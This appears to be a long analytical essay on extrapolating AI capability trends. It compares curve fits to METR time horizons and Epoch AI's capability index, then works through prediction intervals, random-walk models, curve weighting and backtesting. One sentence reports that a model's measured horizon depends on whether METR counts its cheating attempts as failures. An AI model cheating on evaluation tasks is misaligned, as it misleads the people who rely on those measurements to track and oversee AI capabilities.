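The reasoning term, *r*, applies only to models trained to reason. If *r* and the base-model term, *b*, are both sigmoids (logistic curves), improvements in reasoning can sustain overall growth after base models start to level off. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then plateau unless there were another breakthrough of similar size.

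Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their mean squared error on the same 15 models.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This table is poor evidence about the shape of progress. The two-component exponential includes METR's simple exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it should be able to fit at least as well, yet its error is more than eight times as large. This must be because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to individual task results but scored them on horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters and that all the errors are in-sample (from the same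 data as the fit). They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

Later models have already exceeded the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and of the 15 models in the fit, o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) were closest to that point. Their horizons are 91 and 110 minutes in the METR data that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reproduces, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, and its lowest alternative estimate for that model is 5 hours 20 minutes.

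The two-component forecast is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low before then. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives less than six hours for July 2026. METR measured twice that for a model released in February, although the larger task suite may explain some of the difference.

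After the predicted divergence, the horizon data are too uncertain to separate the two forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, has a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, which looks like a plateau, and 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out. The ECI is more informative. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, up from the record of 162.5 in June. The straight trend line Epoch AI fitted to models up to June gives between 165 and 166 for September. Capabilities on this index had not levelled off two months after the predicted divergence, though two months is a short test.

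Ge and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on when the plateau comes. If exponential growth comes from a succession of technologies that each level off, extending the trend assumes that new ones will keep arriving in time. Past horizons show that they have done so before, but provide no direct information about whether the next one will.

### Four curves fitted to METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested several curve shapes on METR's newer task suite, with AI systems up to GPT-5.2. METR estimates each system's horizon and then fits a line to the horizons. Moss instead estimated everything in one Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions about the parameters with the data to get a distribution of plausible values. In this model, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm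 of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

Moss then let average ability follow four curves over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, the linear curve means the horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The dates below are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches each threshold.

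| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic fits give dates 10 months apart for the one-month threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year one. The quadratic's mean date for 125 years is a year and a half before the linear interval begins. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so a reader who saw only the linear forecast wouldn't know that another well-fitting curve gives a date outside the linear interval.

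Moss compared the fits using a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model predicts each result from the others. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and Moss treats the fits as equally good. This kind of score has little power to distinguish the curves, because the model gives each AI system its own deviation from the trend. The model can therefore predict a missing GPT-5 result from GPT-5's other results, whichever curve connects GPT-5 to later systems.

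Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, the range assumed before seeing any data, so a singularity date from such a fit mostly reflects that assumption. The data did rule out a power law with slowing growth, but the saturating curve, which does slow down, fits about as well, so other kinds of slowdown remain possible.

One of the METR researchers who replied below the post pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and again found little difference between the scores, about three points at most. But the older data introduced a visible kink, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The kink suggests a piecewise trend, but Moss did not fit one because the computations take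 a long time.

The discussion also weakened Moss's other main claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss distinguished the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty from the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. The second is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For the newest model the METR researcher compared, Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR's was 42 minutes.

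Moss had assumed that METR's figure was for tasks of average difficulty. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so its figure is closer to the one for random tasks. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure measures either quantity. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because errors in experts' estimates of task length made tasks of equal length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

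The choice of curve affects the dates more than the disagreement over levels does. Under the linear trend, switching from average to random tasks delays the 80% date for a 125-year horizon from December 2032 to August 2034. With random tasks, switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves that date from August 2034 back to December 2030. All of Moss's intervals are too narrow because the model treats human task times as exact. Moss also did not test how much the results depend on the priors.

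### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI has been the other main testing ground for these shapes. Its method comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues modelled the score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = σ[α_*b* (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)]

Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 2, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 would score 11%.

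Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the nearly steady rise in capability over time that it shows was not built into the equation.

The equation does not fix the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every *C* and *D*. The paper set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 instead, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points.

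The paper also related capability to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The fit is fairly close (R² of 0.85). It implies that a 14-point rise in the ECI multiplies the horizon by almost nine, which at the index's current pace means the horizon doubles about every four months. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and a line that bends upwards to superexponential growth.

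Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so old scores can change when it adds new results, as its *FAQ* explains. GPT-4's score rose from 125.8 in an analysis of data up to December 2025 to 126.2 in the September 2026 data. That shift is small, but GPT-4's 90% interval in the later data runs from 121 to 130, so the start of the series is much less certain than it looks when only the point estimates are plotted.

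In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, a change described in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry dated 4 November. The stated benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The old method searched for the single best value of each parameter, while a Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of values, each implying its own trend. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated a day later, still showed growth of 14 points a year.

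The index remains ambiguous even with better uncertainty estimates. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post by outside researchers, rebuilds Barry's model and extends it to four kinds of ability. The post reports that four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which placed human performance slightly differently on the scale and moved the projected dates for AI to overtake top human performers by a few months to years.

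### A break, a smooth acceleration or an effect of the scale

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared a straight line with two joined lines that break at the best-fitting date, using the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI found the break at 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90% in the headline.

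The evidence for this break is moderate. The BIC is 47.0 for the joined lines and 50.4 for the single line, a difference of 3.4. The joined lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resamples of the data. The 90% intervals are 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had found a similar break, with growth 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the twofold increase they required to count as a detected acceleration. In tests on simulated data, their method usually found a real doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

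Reasoning models could have caused the bend in April 2024, even though the first ones came out five months later. The method requires the two lines to meet, so it has to represent a sudden jump as an earlier bend. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line starts nearly five points higher in September 2024. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a jump in September would produce a bend at about the date that Epoch AI found.

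The analysis of the joined lines did not include a smooth acceleration. In a report of April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight candidate shapes that did allow for one, including a quadratic, a power law and a hyperbolic curve. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which means it fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index. On each measure, however, several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

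Newer models allow a further test. A quadratic fitted to the 11 models that set ECI records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 predicts a score of 177 for June 2026, while a straight line fitted to the six reasoning models among them predicts 162.0. The actual record that month was 162.5. These are not true forecasts, because the scores come from the September 2026 data and the decision to separate reasoning models benefits from hindsight. Growth was also nearly 15 points a year both from the first reasoning model to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. For public models on this index, a one-time change around the arrival of reasoning models fits better than continuous acceleration.

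Third, the acceleration may depend on the units. *General capability*, an essay on the scales researchers use for AI, compares the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. Going from 115 to 130 therefore need not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. If Epoch AI counted every point above 130 as half a point, the ranking of models would stay the same, but most of the acceleration would disappear.

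Such a rescaling would, however, break the logistic relation between capability and benchmark scores, so the data constrain the scale to some extent. Only one measure in the April 2026 report did not accelerate. Epoch AI built it with a similar statistical model, so the method evidently does not produce an acceleration automatically, although that series is short. Growth in METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time, sped up by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI.

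The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern than the units. All three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because programs can check the answers. The acceleration may be real for those tasks but much weaker elsewhere. A forecaster who uses the faster slope to predict when AI will automate research is assuming that AI will improve just as quickly at the rest of research work.

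The scale also becomes less precise as models approach the top of the hardest benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that models this effect, estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The slope of the logistic curve at a score *s* is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the index at 95% as at 50%. New benchmarks help, but Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. A change in the trend's slope is therefore hardest to confirm at the end of the series.

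### What scores of fit can decide

A score such as the BIC can show that a shape fits past data too poorly to be worth extending, or that an extra parameter improves the fit too little to justify including it. For the ECI records, the BIC supports the claim that growth since 2024 differs from earlier growth. It doesn't support the claim that the new rate will last, because a curve that flattens in 2028 would have had the same BIC.

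Expanding-window cross-validation is better suited to forecasting because it scores predictions about later models. But it only tests predictions as far ahead as its test window, so good results at six months do not show that a curve will predict well at six years. The series is also so short that the few available windows overlap. Finally, the test can favor candidate curves that were chosen with hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, when the first ECI window ends, could not have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, because nobody had released one.

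Waiting for more data may not settle the matter either, because the measurements that could distinguish the curves may lie beyond the range the test can measure reliably. In the invented series at the start of this discussion, the quadratic and hyperbolic curves don't differ by a factor of two until 15 months after the last measurement. By then even the quadratic gives a horizon of about 360 hours, or more than two working months. METR considered its mid-2026 task suite reliable only up to 16 hours.

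A forecaster therefore needs reasons other than the score for choosing a shape. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has reason to give weight to accelerating curves, and someone who thinks developers are running out of data or money has reason to give weight to a plateau. In an example from Moss, a forecaster who weights the quadratic and the power law equally, and requires an 80% success rate on randomly chosen tasks, gets a mean date of about April 2031 for a 125-year horizon.

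This works only if every curve eventually reaches the threshold. If the forecaster also gives a 20% probability to a plateau below it, there is no mean date, because in a fifth of cases the threshold is never reached. The forecaster then has to state the probability that the horizon reaches 125 years, along with the range of dates if it does. Leaving out the plateau would give an average that looks precise but is too early.

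## Calculating how uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast

After choosing a curve, a forecaster calculates how far future values could fall from it. This range widens as the forecast gets longer, because a small error in the slope adds up with every month of extrapolation. A standard formula gives the range for a straight line with independent errors. AI data rarely meet both conditions, and accounting for this usually widens the range.

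### The formula for a straight line

The prediction interval for a model released at a future date *t*_f is

*ŷ* ± *q* × *s* × √[1 + 1/*n* + (*t*_f − *t̄*)²/*S*]

Here *ŷ* is the value of the line at that date and *n* is the number of models. As before, *t̄* is the average release date and *S* is the sum of squared distances of the dates from that average. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by *n* − 2 and taking the square root gives the typical residual, *s*. The multiplier *q* comes from Student's *t* distribution and is larger with fewer models, because fewer points give a rougher estimate of the scatter. For a 95% interval, *q* is close to 1.96 with many models but 3.18 with five.

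Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own deviation from the line, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with the length of the forecast.

Five models from 2025 in METR's January 2026 table make a small example. The calculation uses base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling.

| Model | Release in 2025 | 50% horizon | Base-2 logarithm | Horizon on the line |
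|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 min | 5.91 | 70 min |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 min | 6.92 | 95 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 101 min | 6.66 | 117 min |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 min | 7.74 | 184 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 min | 8.32 | 350 min |

The average release date is 19 June, and *S* is 45,470 when time is in days. The slope is 0.00848 doublings a day, or one doubling every 118 days. The typical residual is 0.31 doublings, a factor of 1.24. Dividing the residual in doublings by √*S* gives the standard error of the slope, 0.00144. The 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimated slope, which corresponds to doubling times from 76 to 257 days.

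| Time after the last model | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 h | 2.4 to 14 h | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 17 h | 4.6 to 63 h | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 50 h | 8 to 309 h | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 426 h | 23 to 7,900 h | 19 |

For the one-year forecast, the three terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 6.0, so uncertainty about the slope accounts for five-sixths of the variance. The small sample also widens the interval. With a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 3.18, the one-year interval would span a factor of 3.1 in each direction, half the current factor.

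The one-year forecast is for November 2026, when Naam reproduced an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to the central forecast, but it is a weak check because Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into task lengths, and because the forecast interval is so wide that almost any plausible value would have fallen within it.

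Forecasters often publish an interval for the growth rate but only a single number for the future value. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) shows 95% intervals for doubling times, then projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The projection uses 80% horizons that double every seven months. METR's interval for the long-run doubling time of 50% horizons is 162 to 223 days. If that interval also holds for 80% horizons, the projection could range from 3,400 to 73,000 times, before allowing for scatter around the trend line.

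All these calculations assume that the trend really is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and that the models' errors are independent.

### Errors that several models share

METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks can raise or lower many horizons together. METR's published intervals do not show how strongly these errors are correlated. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, as it explains in its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) also notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons because the models' results are correlated.

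The five models above may show this effect. METR's intervals for them imply a typical measurement error of 0.46 doublings, yet the models lie only 0.31 doublings from the line. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because they move the whole line without adding to the scatter around it. With only five models, the pattern could also be due to chance. If the errors are shared, the prediction interval is too narrow, because the formula estimates all uncertainty from the scatter.

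Errors can also resemble those of neighbouring models without being common to the whole series. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. It might arise if several successive models were unusually good at one kind of task that the suite contains in large numbers. In a long series of evenly spaced releases, if the correlation between neighbouring errors is ρ and fades steadily with distance, the variance of the slope is larger than the standard formula implies by a factor of about

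(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples and the slope interval should be 1.7 times as wide. Estimating ρ requires far more than five points. The five residuals here alternate in sign, which is no evidence of positive autocorrelation. But they don't rule it out either, because a line fitted to so few points tends to produce alternating residuals.

### Shocks that persist

The straight-line formula also treats every deviation from the line as temporary. GPT-5 lies above the line, but the formula predicts that the next model will be back on it, within the usual scatter. That makes sense if the test tasks happened to suit GPT-5. If the gain came from a better training method, later models would keep it, and the forecast should start from the new level.

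A *random walk with drift* represents the case in which all gains and losses last:

*y*_t = *y*_(t−1) + μ + *n*_t

Each year the logarithm of the quantity changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock *n*_t. Each year's change starts where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of many technologies. They estimated the drift as the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extended it from the latest value. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the variance of the error *τ* years ahead is

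*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The forecast multiplies this error by *τ*, so its variance is multiplied by *τ*². The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. With *m* at 5, the standard error grows from 1.1*K* at one year to 3.2*K* at five years and 10*K* at 20. Raising *m* to 16 reduces the standard error at 20 years to 6.7*K*.

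The data came mainly from a Santa Fe Institute database. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then tested the method by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the latest six years of data (five yearly changes) and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated shock size for its technology so that they could pool the errors from all 53.

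The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation in the yearly changes and added a term for it:

*y*_t − *y*_(t−1) = μ + *v*_t + θ*v*_(t−1)

A shock *v* now has a further effect of θ*v* in the following year. With θ at 0.63, the shock eventually moves the level by 1.63*v*, and the predicted errors match the observed ones over nearly the whole range. The main weakness is that θ was chosen to best match the forecast errors. Estimates from the cost series themselves average only about 0.25, and errors simulated with that value are too small. Still, the single fitted value accounts for errors at 20 different forecast lengths, which the fitting did not guarantee.

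Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast shows how much autocorrelation matters. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. They estimated a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Without the autocorrelation term, the same formula gives 1.3%.

These results may overstate how well extrapolation works for AI. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that had improved over the whole record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 they dropped. Their forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the maximum they tested, 16 yearly changes. That suggests the underlying rates were fairly stable, whereas AI forecasters often discard older data because they think the rate has changed.

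Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, but AI horizons are growing too fast for that relation to help much. The fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, while the five-model trend is growing 8.6-fold a year. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit between speed and shock size, extended that far, gives yearly shocks of a factor of 5.2, while their power-law fit gives a factor of 2.4.

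A random walk fitted to the five METR horizons, with the shocks scaled for the uneven gaps between releases, also predicts a horizon of 50 hours after a year. But its 95% interval runs from 18 minutes to more than 8,000 hours, a factor of 167 each way. This is far too wide, because the calculation treats every fluctuation as a lasting change. For example, the measured horizon fell from 121 minutes for o3 to 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, released 36 days later, and the random walk treats this drop as a real loss of ability.

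A better model would include both temporary measurement errors and lasting shocks. Its interval should usually lie between the factor of 6 from the straight line and the factor of 167, though these five points aren't enough to determine where. METR's measurement error is larger than the scatter around the line, so the points show no sign of lasting shocks, but nine months is too short a period to rule them out.

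### Weighting several curves

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), shows how much uncertainty an interval based on a single curve leaves out. METR tested how much several sources of error affected the forecast date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon, including the choice of tasks and models, random variation between attempts, and noise in the human completion times. For each source, it randomly changed the data 10,000 times and recalculated the date. The resulting 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. METR noted that this interval excluded future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, and that these two sources accounted for most of METR's uncertainty.

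More resampling would not have accounted for a change in the trend, because a bootstrap fits the same kind of curve to every resampled data set. If that curve is an exponential, none of the forecasts can include a slowdown that starts next year. Fitting only the data from 2024 and 2025 moved about half the probability to late 2026 and 2027, before the original interval began. METR had little confidence in that version because it used just seven frontier models.

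There is also no theory predicting that the exponential growth should last. METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so Nguyen and Fithian call the observed growth entirely empirical. The past trend is more credible because the method did not impose it, but this is no reason to expect the same growth to continue.

A change in slope can push the outcome outside a very wide interval. If growth in the five-model series had sped up 1.9-fold after its last point, as METR found for Anthropic's internal index, the horizon would have reached about 340 hours a year later, above the interval's upper limit of 309 hours. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up at Anthropic could be from 1.3 to 3 times, which would give 95 to 3,600 hours. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case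 the old trend line was a poor baseline.

To include such possibilities, a forecaster can give each curve a weight and combine their whole distributions. If curve *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, central forecast *m*ᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the variance of the combined forecast is

Σ *w*ᵢσᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²

where *m̄* is the weighted average of the central forecasts. The first sum is the average uncertainty within the curves. The second is the disagreement between them, which a bootstrap of one curve leaves out.

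In an invented example, three curves predict the horizon in two years. An exponential, weighted 50%, predicts 400 hours; an accelerating curve, weighted 30%, predicts 3,200 hours; and a slowing curve, weighted 20%, predicts 50 hours. Each prediction has a standard deviation of one doubling. The 95% interval is 100 to 1,600 hours for the exponential alone and 23 to 8,300 hours for the three curves combined. Disagreement between the curves accounts for 82% of the combined variance.

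Averaging only the central forecasts would hide that disagreement. The weighted average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is about 490 hours, which looks like a small correction to the exponential forecast. Averaging also removes little error when the methods tend to make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the errors of the two methods had the same sign and a similar size. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 2.5%.

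Statistical scores can supply weights, but they measure fit to the past. One common method makes each weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). Epoch AI's broken line for the ECI trend had a BIC 3.4 lower than the single line, so it would get 85% of the weight and the single line 15%. These are reasonable odds on whether growth changed in 2024, but not on whether it will change again. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that curves with crossing dates years apart fit the data almost equally well.

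The weights must therefore come mainly from judgement about what drives progress, and that judgement can largely determine the forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which one parameter sets how strongly horizon growth accelerates. There is little data on this parameter, and METR notes that changing it can move the predicted date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

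Publishing results under several sets of weights shows readers how much the results depend on the weights. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster cuts the weight on the accelerating curve from 30% to 15% and raises the weight on the slowing curve to 35%. The 95% interval changes only slightly, to between 18 and 6,300 hours, but the probability of a horizon above 1,600 hours falls from 26% to 14%. A reader who cares about very capable systems would miss that drop if they compared only the intervals.

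### From a band of values to a range of dates

Many forecasts are about when AI will reach a threshold, not how capable it will be on a given date. A forecaster can find the range of dates by drawing a horizontal line across the same chart at the threshold. This line crosses the upper edge of the prediction band at the early end of the range, the central forecast at the median date, and the lower edge at the late end.

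For the five METR models, the central line crosses the 167-hour threshold in June 2027. The 95% band gives a range from September 2026 to November 2029, which is from 9 months before the central date to 29 months after it. The prediction formula also gives the probability that a model released on a particular date would exceed the threshold.

| Release date | Probability of a horizon above 167 hours |
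|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | 10% |
| Mid-June 2027 | 50% |
| End of December 2027 | 84% |
| End of December 2028 | 96% |
| End of December 2029 | 98% |

The range of forecast dates extends further after the central estimate than before it, because the time needed equals the distance to the threshold divided by the growth rate. At the last model's release, the fitted line was 4.8 doublings below the threshold. At the central rate of 3.1 doublings a year, the line covers that distance in 19 months. The 95% slope interval extends about 1.7 doublings a year either side of the central rate. The line reaches the threshold in 12 months at the fast end (4.8 doublings a year) and 41 months at the slow end (1.4 doublings a year), which is 7 months earlier and 22 months later than the central estimate.

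If the slope could be close to zero, the late end of the date range becomes almost meaningless. In this example, the 99% interval for the slope barely excludes zero, and the corresponding date range ends more than 350 years from now. At a slightly higher confidence level, the date range has no end. The average date is also useless in such cases because a few extremely late dates dominate it, so forecasters should report the median and other percentiles.

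Persistent shocks make the skew much stronger. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical competitor to solar power that cost a third as much in 2013 and did not improve on average. On the central forecast, solar becomes cheaper in 2024. If the competitor's cost stays constant, their formula gives a 10% probability that solar is cheaper by 2018, 6 years before the midpoint, but the probability does not reach 90% until about 2045, 21 years after it. Random changes in the competitor's cost would widen the range further without moving the midpoint.

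The threshold may be uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated when developers will stop making training runs longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year, but beyond some length a developer does better to delay the start and use improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI put that limit at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It repeatedly drew a growth trend and a limit at random from their bootstrap distributions and recorded when the trend reached the limit. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. At 1.4x a year, uncertainty about the limit alone can make the date a year earlier or a year and a half later, so a more precise estimate of the growth rate would not have narrowed the forecast much.

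Simulation also works for several weighted curves. In each run, the forecaster picks a curve with probability proportional to its weight, draws its parameters and shocks, and follows the path until it first crosses the threshold. Recording the first crossing matters when shocks persist, because a path can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Probabilities calculated separately for each date would miss the earlier crossing.

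Paths that never reach 167 hours must still be counted when calculating the median and other percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gives the five-model trend a weight of 80% and a plateau below 167 hours a weight of 20%. The median date moves only from June to August 2027, when 62.5% of the paths that follow the trend, and therefore half of all paths, have reached 167 hours. But the probability of reaching 167 hours never exceeds 80%, so the forecast has no 90th-percentile date.

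## Checking past extrapolations against what happened

A calculated prediction interval is a prediction of how large a forecast's errors will be. Forecasters can test it by backtesting, which means forecasting from a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened, as Farmer and Lafond did for 53 technologies. The AI data series are too short for more than a handful of backtests, and several of the published ones are not fair tests.

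### How to run a fair backtest

The forecaster picks a past date, the origin, and freezes both the data and the forecasting rule there. The data include only models released by the origin, with the values published by then. The rule covers every choice that affects the forecast: which models count, how many years the fit uses, the shape of the curve, whether the forecast starts from the fitted line or the latest model, and how to calculate the interval. It must also define the target precisely, as in "the longest horizon METR has published by 1 March 2026", because a vague target like "the next big model" would let the forecaster later choose whichever model best matches the forecast.

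For quantities that grow exponentially, a convenient score for the central forecast is

log₂(outcome / forecast)

A score of 0 is a perfect forecast, and a score of 1 means the outcome was twice the forecast. For time horizons, an error of one doubling is less serious in Fithian's flat region between 2 and 30 minutes.

Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes. A forecaster could easily contain more by making every interval enormous, so a good score also penalises width. The interval score does this for an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

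(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome from the interval

The score for an 80% interval is its width plus 10 times the distance from the interval to the outcome, which is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. Measured in doublings, an 80% interval from 10 to 40 hours has a width of 2. It scores 2 if the outcome is 30 hours, but 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 if the outcome is 80 hours, which is one doubling above the interval. An interval from 5 to 160 hours contains both outcomes, so it scores 5 either way.

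The forecaster then moves the origin forward, adds the data that appeared in the meantime, and repeats the forecast with the same rule. One-year forecasts made six months apart share half of their period, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

Revised data can invalidate a backtest. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes in August 2025 and at 214 minutes on its new tasks in January 2026. A backtest that starts in August 2025 from 214 minutes uses a number that nobody had at the time. METR keeps its original series online next to the current one, along with a log of changes, so forecasters can recover the old values. Outcomes can also be missing. The log, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon, and one of these may be more capable than the best model METR has measured.

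Hindsight can also affect the rule for choosing the start date. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended their trend line for frontier capability from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which made the test as hard as possible. This is more honest than choosing an easy date, but the result doesn't show how large a typical error would be. The capability scores also came from a single fit that included benchmark results from after the start date.

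Sometimes the data do not allow a fair test. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found the evidence too patchy and inconsistent, and audited it instead.

### Training compute

In 2024 Epoch AI checked its recommended growth rate of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 (3×10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to predict the compute of the two largest models then known. It also fitted trends using only models from before GPT-3, and found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table extends those two rates to the same dates.

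| Growth per year | Data behind the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Up to May 2024 | 1×10^25 | 4×10^25 |
| 5x | Up to May 2024 | 3×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| 3.2x | Up to June 2020 | 0.8×10^25 | 1.8×10^25 |
| 6.9x | Up to June 2020 | 6.6×10^25 | 27×10^25 |
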